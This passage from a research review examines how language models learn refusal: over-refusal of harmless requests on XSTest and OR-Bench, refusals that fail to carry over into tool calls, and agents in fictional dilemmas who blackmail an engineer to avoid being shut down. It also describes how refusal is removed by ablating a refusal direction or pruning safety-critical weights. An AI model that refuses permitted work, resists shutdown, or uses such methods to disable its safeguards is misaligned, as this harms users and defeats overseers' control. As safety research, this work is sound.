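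| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusal, but all eight models refused less once they could see the tools, and less still when they had to act. The size of the last drop is uncertain because the researchers measured refusal with a judge model in chat but checked for harmful function calls in the settings with tools. Information about harm could still be read from the models' internal activity in every setting, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm to refuse to act than to refuse to answer.

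Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusal in chat failed to carry over to tools. They gave five models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools, and computed

transfer failure = unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat / all requests refused in chat

The rate was 9.8% for Command R 7B, 13.2% for Gemma 3 27B, 22.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.7% for Mistral 7B and 51.9% for Qwen3 14B. Command R's rate was low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. The requests in the versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

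A model can even refuse a request and attempt it in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on requests for protected data, many in the form of known attacks. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 conversations with a refusal, but it had attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, with the model refusing only after it saw what the tool returned. Still, the results suggest that learning to write a refusal doesn't necessarily teach a model to withhold the action.

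Simple reminders restored some of the lost refusals. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of conversations with standard instructions, and in 73% when a few added sentences told it to check that each action was authorized and to explain any refusal. All six models improved. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, similar reminders cut Gemma's transfer failures from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that repeating the original request and image just before the final response restored some refusals in models that use tools to examine images. The original request may become less prominent as tool results accumulate.

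A reminder adds no new examples of harm, so the models must already have been able to tell that many of the requests they acted on were harmful. This suggests a refusal rule with limited scope more than a lack of memorized cases. A stronger test would be to train a model to refuse harmful tool calls in one field, such as finance, and see whether it also stops making them in healthcare and law.

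## Has the model learned harm, or the look of harmful requests?

Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, counts against the idea that the model memorized isolated exceptions, because those should not extend to new harmless requests. It also counts against the idea that the model learned an accurate rule about harm, because a model with that rule would answer harmless requests however people worded them. More useful evidence comes from looking at which harmless requests a model refuses and what they have in common with the harmful requests in its training data.

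### Harmless questions with a dangerous word

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. For example, "Where can I buy a can of coke?" shares a word with a request for cocaine, and a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. The researchers read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusing and answering. The table gives the results for the harmless questions. A system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation.

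| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral's low over-refusal rate without a system prompt is not a success, because it also complied with more unsafe questions than any other model. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions. A few sentences of instructions greatly changed the refusal rates of Llama and Mistral without changing any weights, so over-refusal depends on the model's overall caution as well as on what it learned from particular examples.

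Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. That fits Llama 2's treatment of a can of coke as an illegal drug, but it fits some other refusals less well. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 recognized the harmless context but still declined to explain how to harm anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned a safe context of this kind. Most of GPT-4's full refusals were of requests for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, where the kind of request seems to matter more than any single word.

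### Harmful requests with the harm removed

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from a harmful training request besides the harm. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove everything harmful. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally and securely.

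GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every entity, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of them, and Level 3 may drop any number. The Level 3 example omits the filing cabinet and keeps only a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with answers, with the objective

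loss = *α* × (loss on refusals) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on ordinary answers)

At *α* = 1, the ordinary answers don't count. The Llama 3 model was a version previously trained to stop refusing. The table gives the percentage of each kind of harmless request that the models refused.

| Request | Llama 3, before | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.2 | Llama 2, before | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
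| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

Changing only the wording (level 1) lowered refusal by less than a point in both models at *α* = 0.2. A model that matched stored sentences, or reacted only to particular words, should have refused these versions noticeably less. Refusal fell clearly only when rewriting removed much of the content. So the models seem to have responded to what a request was about, and they also refused harmless requests about the same things.

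Resemblance to harmful requests can't explain all of the model's refusals. When the researchers used the Alpaca instructions as the harmless data, the same Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems, which have almost nothing in common with burglary or fraud. This model must also have acquired a general habit of refusing.

The researchers' remedy gives better evidence about resemblance. They replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 triggers, each paired with an answer. Llama 3's refusals of math problems fell to 1.0%, and its refusals of ordinary chat questions fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. On the hardest subset of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. But the model also answered more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, 8.0% instead of 1.4%, compared with 85.7% before any of this training.

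Harmless examples further from the harmful ones worked less well. The model refused 54.6% of the chat questions with level 2 rewordings as the harmless data, and 60.3% with level 3. A trigger differs from its source mainly in the harmful part, so the model has to use that part to decide whether to refuse. More distant examples also differ in other ways, which the model can use instead. Wu and colleagues relied on the same principle when they put harmful and harmless requests into matching disguises.

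### How one refusal spreads to other requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal by following a single training step. Suppose the model takes one step on a request *x* paired with a refusal *y*. For another request *x*′, the log-probability of the same reply changes by approximately

Δ log *P*(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −*η* × *A*(*x*′) × *K*(*x*′, *x*) × *G*(*x*, *y*)

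*G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's token scores on *x*, so training pushes those scores in the direction −*G*. *K* measures how much pushing the scores for *x* also moves the scores for *x*′. It is the product of the two requests' score gradients with respect to the weights. *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, and *η* is the learning rate. The formula resembles an influence function without the inverse Hessian. Lu and colleagues apply it only to the first token of the reply.

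An invented example with two weights shows how refusal spreads. Suppose the refusal score has the gradient (2, 1) for a question about killing a person, (2, 0) for one about killing a Python process, and (0, 0.5) for one about hurricanes. Their dot products with the first gradient are 5, 4 and 0.5. A small update along the first gradient that raises the harmful question's refusal score by 1 unit therefore raises the programming question's by 0.8 and the hurricane question's by 0.1. After many such updates, the model may refuse the programming question even though no training example paired that question with a refusal.

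Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless look-alikes rose together. In the smallest model, *K* between the two kinds of request was high from the start and hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the model already grouped them together after pretraining. The probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through fine-tuning.

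A high *K* doesn't explain much by itself. *K* measures how readily training on one request affects another, so it partly restates the over-refusal it is supposed to explain. It also can't distinguish shared words from a shared topic or tone. It isn't a simple measure of closeness in meaning either, because the harmless look-alikes had a higher average *K* with ordinary requests than ordinary requests had with each other.

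An intervention on *K* is more informative. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues trained the middle of each network to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently, without teaching it any replies. This step, which they call contrastive refinement, used 250 harmless questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, and it lowered *K* between the two kinds. For comparison, they added the same harmless questions to the safety training as ordinary examples. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that the model refused, then the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

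| Model | Safety training only | Look-alikes added as examples | Contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 / 72 | 31 / 77 | 17 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 95 | 47 / 95 | 29 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41 / 93 | 41 / 91 | 15 / 91 |

Separating the two kinds of request beforehand cut over-refusal by 11 to 37 points and reduced safety by at most 2 points. This supports the claim that over-refusal spreads through shared representations. The refined models did slightly worse on several knowledge tests. For example, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

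### Between a list and a principle

If *K* stays roughly constant during training, adding up all the updates gives a simple picture of what the model has learned:

refusal score(*x*) ≈ starting score + Σ *a*ᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − Σ *b*ⱼ*K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the harmful training requests and the second over the harmless ones. The numbers *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ reflect how strongly training pushed on each example. The model refuses when the score passes a threshold, which means it refuses requests that are similar enough to the harmful examples and different enough from the harmless ones.

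If *K* is high only between near-copies, such a rule works like a list of memorized cases, because each example affects only near-copies of itself. If *K* is high between any two harmful requests and low between harmful and harmless ones, the rule is hard to tell apart from a principle about harm. In the experiments, small chat models fell somewhere in between. Refusal spread well beyond near-copies, to requests that shared only a broad subject with the training data, but it spread to harmless and harmful requests alike.

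The same picture can explain the failures on past-tense requests, which may lie too far from the harmful examples. It also explains why a few hundred well-chosen examples can fix so many failures, since each one shifts the scores of everything near it. But the formula describes small training steps, and its sums are exact only if *K* stays fixed. Lu and colleagues also studied only models with at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's results on XSTest in 2023 show that a larger model can separate many of these pairs, but not whether it does so by judging harm or by using a finer measure of similarity.

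### Leaving out the apology

Most safety data shows the model a refusal ("I can't help with that") with little explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* tests whether training on the explanation teaches a different rule. The researchers split each of 256 safety replies into a refusal statement and a rationale explaining what was wrong with the request. They fine-tuned pretrained models on the refusal statements, the rationales or both. They also made two versions of the rationale, one that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, and one that referred only to "this kind of behavior". The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct and harmless requests from XSTest that each model answered.

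| Safety replies | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Mistral 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 2 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Refusal only | 2 | 48 | 1 | 56 |
| Rationale only | 6 | 71 | 6 | 75 |
| Rationale only, generic | 2 | 66 | 3 | 69 |
| Rationale only, names the act | 5 | 80 | 8 | 83 |

Training Llama on rationales alone reduced the share of harmless requests it failed to answer fully from 61% to 29%, or to 20% when the rationales named the act. The share of harmful requests it answered rose by a few percentage points. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, the rationale-only models did about as well as those trained on both parts. Zhang and colleagues found that replies written for the specific request also tended to last better under further training.

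Adding a rationale after the refusal made both models answer fewer harmless requests than with the refusal alone. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows the refusal comes too late to affect the decision. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the reply raised the share of harmless requests Llama answered from 39% to 60%.

Much of the over-refusal came from using the same opening in every safety reply, whatever the opening said. When every rationale in the safety data began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless requests. The phrase isn't a refusal, but it appeared only in safety replies, so the model could learn to connect it to any feature that harmful requests tend to share. Wording the refusal in fifteen different ways reduced the problem, and Llama then answered 55%.

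In another test, the researchers trained five models, each with the refusal statement attached only to replies about one word (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* or *shoot*). Each model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the other four did, by about 6 to 17 percentage points. But all five also answered fewer harmless questions about money than a model trained without refusal statements. That model answered 60% of them, while the four trained to refuse over a different word answered 42%. The training therefore taught the models both to associate refusal with one word and to refuse more broadly.

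The advantage of rationales appeared even without further training. The researchers put two safety examples and three ordinary ones in the prompt of a pretrained Llama model. The model answered 81% of the harmless requests when the safety examples contained only rationales and 52% when they also contained refusals. It must have inferred a pattern from those few examples using what it had learned in pretraining.

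### Reasoning about the request before replying

When a model reasons before it replies, its reasoning may affect its decision. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early training method that makes use of this, which the company used for its o1 model. Researchers gave a reasoning model the text of the relevant safety policy, had it reason about a request and reply, and kept the good results. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining text, so that it had to learn the policy's content. Finally, they rewarded replies based on the judgments of a second model that could read the policy.

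In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, recognized that the user wanted to hide payments from the police, recalled the policy and refused. Such reasoning could help with disguised requests in the same way as restating them plainly. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless XSTest questions. It also reports that the training transferred strongly to unfamiliar situations, but the announcement gives no figures for this. Because o1 is also better at reasoning in general, it might have done better than GPT-4o even if OpenAI had trained it on ordinary refusals.

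Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, come closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning. They trained three pretrained models in three ways: on plain replies, on replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and with a preference method called ORPO, which also shows the model a worse reply to avoid. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, many of them disguised. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

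| Model | Test | Before | Plain replies | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| | XSTest, harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
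| | XSTest, harmless requests refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| | XSTest, harmless requests refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, by 17 to 38 points, and also reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT. A general change in caution can't produce both effects. But reasoning helped little or not at all on WildJailbreak, so it didn't give the models a principle they could apply to every disguised request. The over-refusal figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which may miss refusals that a reasoning model words differently.

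ORPO made the models safer than reasoning did and caused less over-refusal than plain replies. Giving reasons is evidently not the only way to teach a better distinction, and contrasting good and bad replies may also help. But ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000, so part of its advantage may come from the data. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity for refusal was more similar between plain replies and ORPO than between either of them and reasoning. This suggests that learning from reasons changes how a model arrives at a refusal as well as how often it refuses.

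Later work suggests that written principles may not be the best thing for models to reason about. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about varied cases instead of relying on a fixed list of rules. They report less harmful output and less over-refusal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that some unsafe behavior survives deliberative alignment and traces it to the base model.

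### Teaching principles instead of sample answers

Developers have also begun to teach models reasons more directly. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving from giving its Claude models a simple list of principles to explaining why they should act in certain ways. Anthropic's researchers tested this approach on AI agents in fictional dilemmas where an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Avoiding a harmful act of the agent's own choosing is different from refusing a user's request, but both raise the question of what models learn from examples.

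In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test. The rate of harmful acts fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. Another dataset showed the model advising users about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and led to better results in a broader audit. Without a final step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of harmful acts was 19%, so practice on the topic alone was not enough.

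Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why sample answers can teach the wrong rule. They trained two copies of a pretrained model on identical conversations expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions. The sample answers fitted both principles, so the explanation determined which one the model learned. A set of refusals can also fit more than one principle.

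The same method worked on the dilemmas for AI agents. Training on documents about the intended principles before fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on replies with reasoning, modeled on the first stage of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, reasoning alone worked about as well in the second model.

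Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other added more detailed subrules of the same total length. Both reduced harmful acts. Models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act. One model did this in 20% of cases with the short list, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the explanations.

These rates of harmful acts don't measure over-refusal, so an agent could score well by becoming reluctant to act at all. To check for this, researchers could pair each dilemma with a version in which the same action is legitimate, such as reporting a real crime with permission, and count how often the agent wrongly holds back.

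## Is refusal one mechanism inside the model or many?

A model that has learned a principle can refuse the same requests as one that has stored a list of cases. To tell the two apart, researchers have also looked inside models for the causes of refusal.

If a model memorized its refusals case by case, its refusal to forge cargo papers and its refusal to explain bomb-making should have largely separate causes, so damaging one should leave the other intact. If it learned a rule, the two refusals should share causes. But shared causes are good evidence for a rule only if they help the model identify a request as harmful, because separately memorized cases could still trigger the same process for writing the reply.

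### A direction that controls refusal

At each layer, a language model represents each token by its activations, a list of often several thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through chat models and compared the averages:

refusal direction = mean activations on harmful instructions − mean activations on harmless instructions

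They computed this difference at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction, then kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. A request's position along this direction is the dot product of its activations with the direction scaled to length 1.

A difference between averages might accompany refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested the effect of changing it in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

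Refusals of different kinds of requests must therefore share some of the model's processing. But averaging over many kinds of harm favors what they have in common, because features specific to fraud or bombs partly cancel out. Refusal can also have causes other than this direction. After the direction was removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its usual system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so the system prompt apparently supported refusal in some other way.

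### Different kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests involving harm, such as hate speech and crime, as well as refusals of questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

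Adding almost any of the 11 directions made three models refuse nearly everything, though the wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, the directions for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced warnings about illegality. The similar refusal rates are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers chose how strongly to add each direction so that the models would refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts.

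Removing directions revealed bigger differences. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Pooled from all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

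A simple picture can explain why the pooled direction worked so much better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part common to all refusals and a part specific to one kind. If these parts are all equally long and at right angles to one another, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is roughly the value for many of the real pairs. Removing one kind's direction then removes only half of the common part. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the common part at full length but shrinks the specific parts, so removing the average removes eleven-twelfths of the common part.

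Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety-style refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the general safety direction had little effect.

They found a similar structure using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Habibi and colleagues used to break a model's activity into features. A small set of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives a clearer example of partial separation. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for refusing requests about the model itself were about 75° apart, and removing either one selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

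These results fit neither a single undivided mechanism nor a set of unconnected ones. They also can't show whether a model has memorized a refusal of one unusual request, because Joad and colleagues averaged over 32 prompts to get each direction.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The refusal direction comes from activations just before the reply, when a model may already be preparing to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful. Models that stop refusing after fine-tuning, or in less common languages, also often retain information about harm.

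Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked whether the harmfulness signal is the same for every kind of harm. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in intent. One pair asked for a plan to grow illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. The pairs gave a harm direction *v*꜀ for each category, and a mixed set gave a general harm direction *v*ᵍ. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

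category residual = *v*꜀ − (*v*꜀ · *v*ᵍ)*v*ᵍ

Here *v*ᵍ has length 1, and the residual is at right angles to it.

They added these residuals to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. In all three models tested, the residuals for adult content and for hate and harassment increased the share of "yes" answers the most. Those for malware and fraud had little effect, so they probably represented the topic more than the harm. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

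Some residuals also made models refuse harmless instructions, but the residuals that most affected judgments of harm did not always cause the most refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate and harassment residual raised the rate of harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals for only 1.0% of instructions, while the illegal-activity residual raised it by 5.1 points and produced refusals for 7.1%. A model can therefore judge a request harmful without refusing it.

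Adding a residual at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two were unrelated at the layer where the researchers added it. Signals about particular kinds of harm may therefore feed into a shared one. But these experiments tested the effects of added signals, so the model may not normally work this way.

### One concept or one opening word?

A single refusal direction could also come from the uniform wording of refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined how the first word of a refusal shapes the activations behind it. If training teaches a model to begin its reply with token *r*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activations is

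gradient = Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ − *w*ᵣ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to token *k*, and *w*ₖ is that token's vector in the output layer. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so toward *w*ᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I", every refusal example moves the activations toward the vector for "I", whether the request is about fraud or explosives.

Labunets measured how concentrated such pulls are with the stable rank. This is the total squared strength of a set of vectors across all directions, divided by the squared strength along their strongest direction. A stable rank of 1 means they all lie along one line. For the opening tokens alone, it has a simple form:

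stable rank = 1 / share of refusals with the most common opening

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 4 if they use four openings equally often. The model's other predictions and earlier layers can change this value, so Labunets also measured real activations in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The activations for 60 harmful prompts, relative to the average for harmless prompts, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

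To test the effect of wording, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different tokens that opened the refusals from 1 to 16. He compared the copies at the point when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. The copies trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

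The chemistry questions weren't harmful, so these refusals probably didn't need a concept of harm to unite them. A single direction may reflect a uniform response, which fits the earlier finding that models learn an arbitrary fixed sentence as readily as a fixed refusal. However, this was one small model, and the new refusals may have used a refusal direction it already had from its original safety training. In the version before any fine-tuning, Labunets found little refusal and no direction that controlled it.

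### Which weights does refusal need?

Directions describe a model's activity while it processes a request. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the weights that produce refusal. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, they scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models by its importance for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for safety but not much for ordinary tasks. When they removed such weights, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0 to over 90%, while general ability stayed mostly intact.

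Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity might help explain why safety training is easy to undo. But when they froze the safety-critical weights, fine-tuning could still weaken refusal unless the changes were small. The model may have learned a way around the original mechanism. Three percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, enough to hold either a rule or a long list. They also identified and tested the weights using requests from the same collection, without separating kinds of harm, so the result doesn't show whether refusing fraud and refusing violence use the same weights.

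Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on 90 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights restored 63 refusals, and copying the attention weights restored 17. In the other pair, the counts were 42 and 5.

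The researchers then added the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding another block reduced refusal at least once. That should not happen if each block held its own independent set of refusals, so the blocks must interact. However, a list of refusals stored across several layers could also depend on such interactions. Each search used at most 30 prompts, too few to tell whether different kinds of harm depended on different blocks.

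### The weights behind harmful answers

The most detailed test of whether different kinds of harm share weights concerns the production of harmful answers, which is different from refusal. For *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. They then estimated how much each weight helped the model produce those answers:

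increase in loss if the weight is set to zero ≈ −weight × gradient of the loss

A large positive value means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers excluded weights that were also important for ordinary instructions, then set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers in three models, even when the researchers used jailbreaks to keep the models from refusing. Scores on most general tests changed little, though the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, especially requests for financial advice. Removing random weights of similar size or the next-highest-scoring weights didn't have the same effect.

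Orgad and colleagues then used the strict split between categories described earlier. They found weights using requests from one category of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. Weights found from malware requests also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and nearly every pair of categories showed similar transfer. The weights found from different categories overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights used to answer trivia questions.

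Removing the malware weights also removed much of the models' ability to produce other kinds of harmful answers, which suggests that the ability isn't stored separately for each kind. But the shared weights are only a small, necessary part of the process, and the rest could still differ from one kind of harm to another. The removed weights don't seem to hold the harmful knowledge itself, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers. Some of the new answers, though, imitated the form of harmful instructions without useful content.

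The researchers could damage either the models' ability to refuse or their ability to produce harmful answers while leaving the other mostly intact. Pruned models could still detect and explain harm, although they often refused to do so until the researchers supplied the start of an answer. Refusal depended on a few consecutive layers, while harmful generation was spread more widely, so the shared weights are only indirect evidence about refusal.

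Safety training nevertheless seems to shape how a model produces harmful answers. In safety-trained models, the researchers could remove much of the ability to produce harmful answers with little loss of general ability, but in most pretrained models the two abilities declined together. They tracked this separation between the two abilities through successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. After pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning, the apparent separation mostly came from refusal and disappeared when they disabled it. After preference training, which rewards better responses over worse ones, the separation remained even with refusal disabled.

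The versions also differed in how long they had trained and on what data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation with refusal disabled, so instruction training alone was not enough to produce it in that model. If safety training is the cause, it affects more than the first words of a refusal, and its effects are partly shared across different kinds of harm.

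### Few weights don't mean memorized cases

Experiments by Orgad and colleagues suggest that a behavior can depend on very few weights without being a memorized exception. They found harmful generation easier to separate from a model's other abilities than factual knowledge, which they couldn't separate in the same way. Yet facts such as the capital of a country are among the clearest cases of things a model has to memorize individually, while different cases of harmful generation had much more in common.

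General abilities can also depend on very few weights. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found individual "super weights" whose removal can ruin a model's performance on almost everything. This doesn't show that the model memorized language as a rare exception, because a weight can also matter this much when many computations pass through it. A general rule may well create such a bottleneck.

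The number of weights a behavior needs is therefore the wrong measure of memorization. It would be more useful to find weights that matter for refusing one narrow kind of request, such as forged cargo papers, and test whether removing them affects refusals of requests for help with other frauds or with violence. Merullo and colleagues isolated weights that affect recitation of memorized text, but their method also weakened arithmetic, so even a selective effect doesn't reliably identify memorized cases.

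### What quantization does to the refusal direction

If compression erased refusal itself, the refusal direction should change or stop working. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the direction after compressing two chat models. They computed Wanda's importance scores on two samples of text. The table gives the cosine similarity between the old and new directions.

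| Compression | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ quantization | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Half of weights pruned, Wanda with general text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Half of weights pruned, Wanda with refusals | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Smallest half of weights pruned | 0.337 | – |

In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal. Quantization barely changed that direction, but pruning often changed it a lot. Some of the change under pruning may come from the method used to find the direction, which often picked a different layer or token position in the pruned model. In the only pruned model where it picked the same layer and position, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.902. A changed direction also didn't always make the model refuse less. In one pruned version of Llama 2, the similarity fell to 0.351, but the model answered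 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% before pruning.

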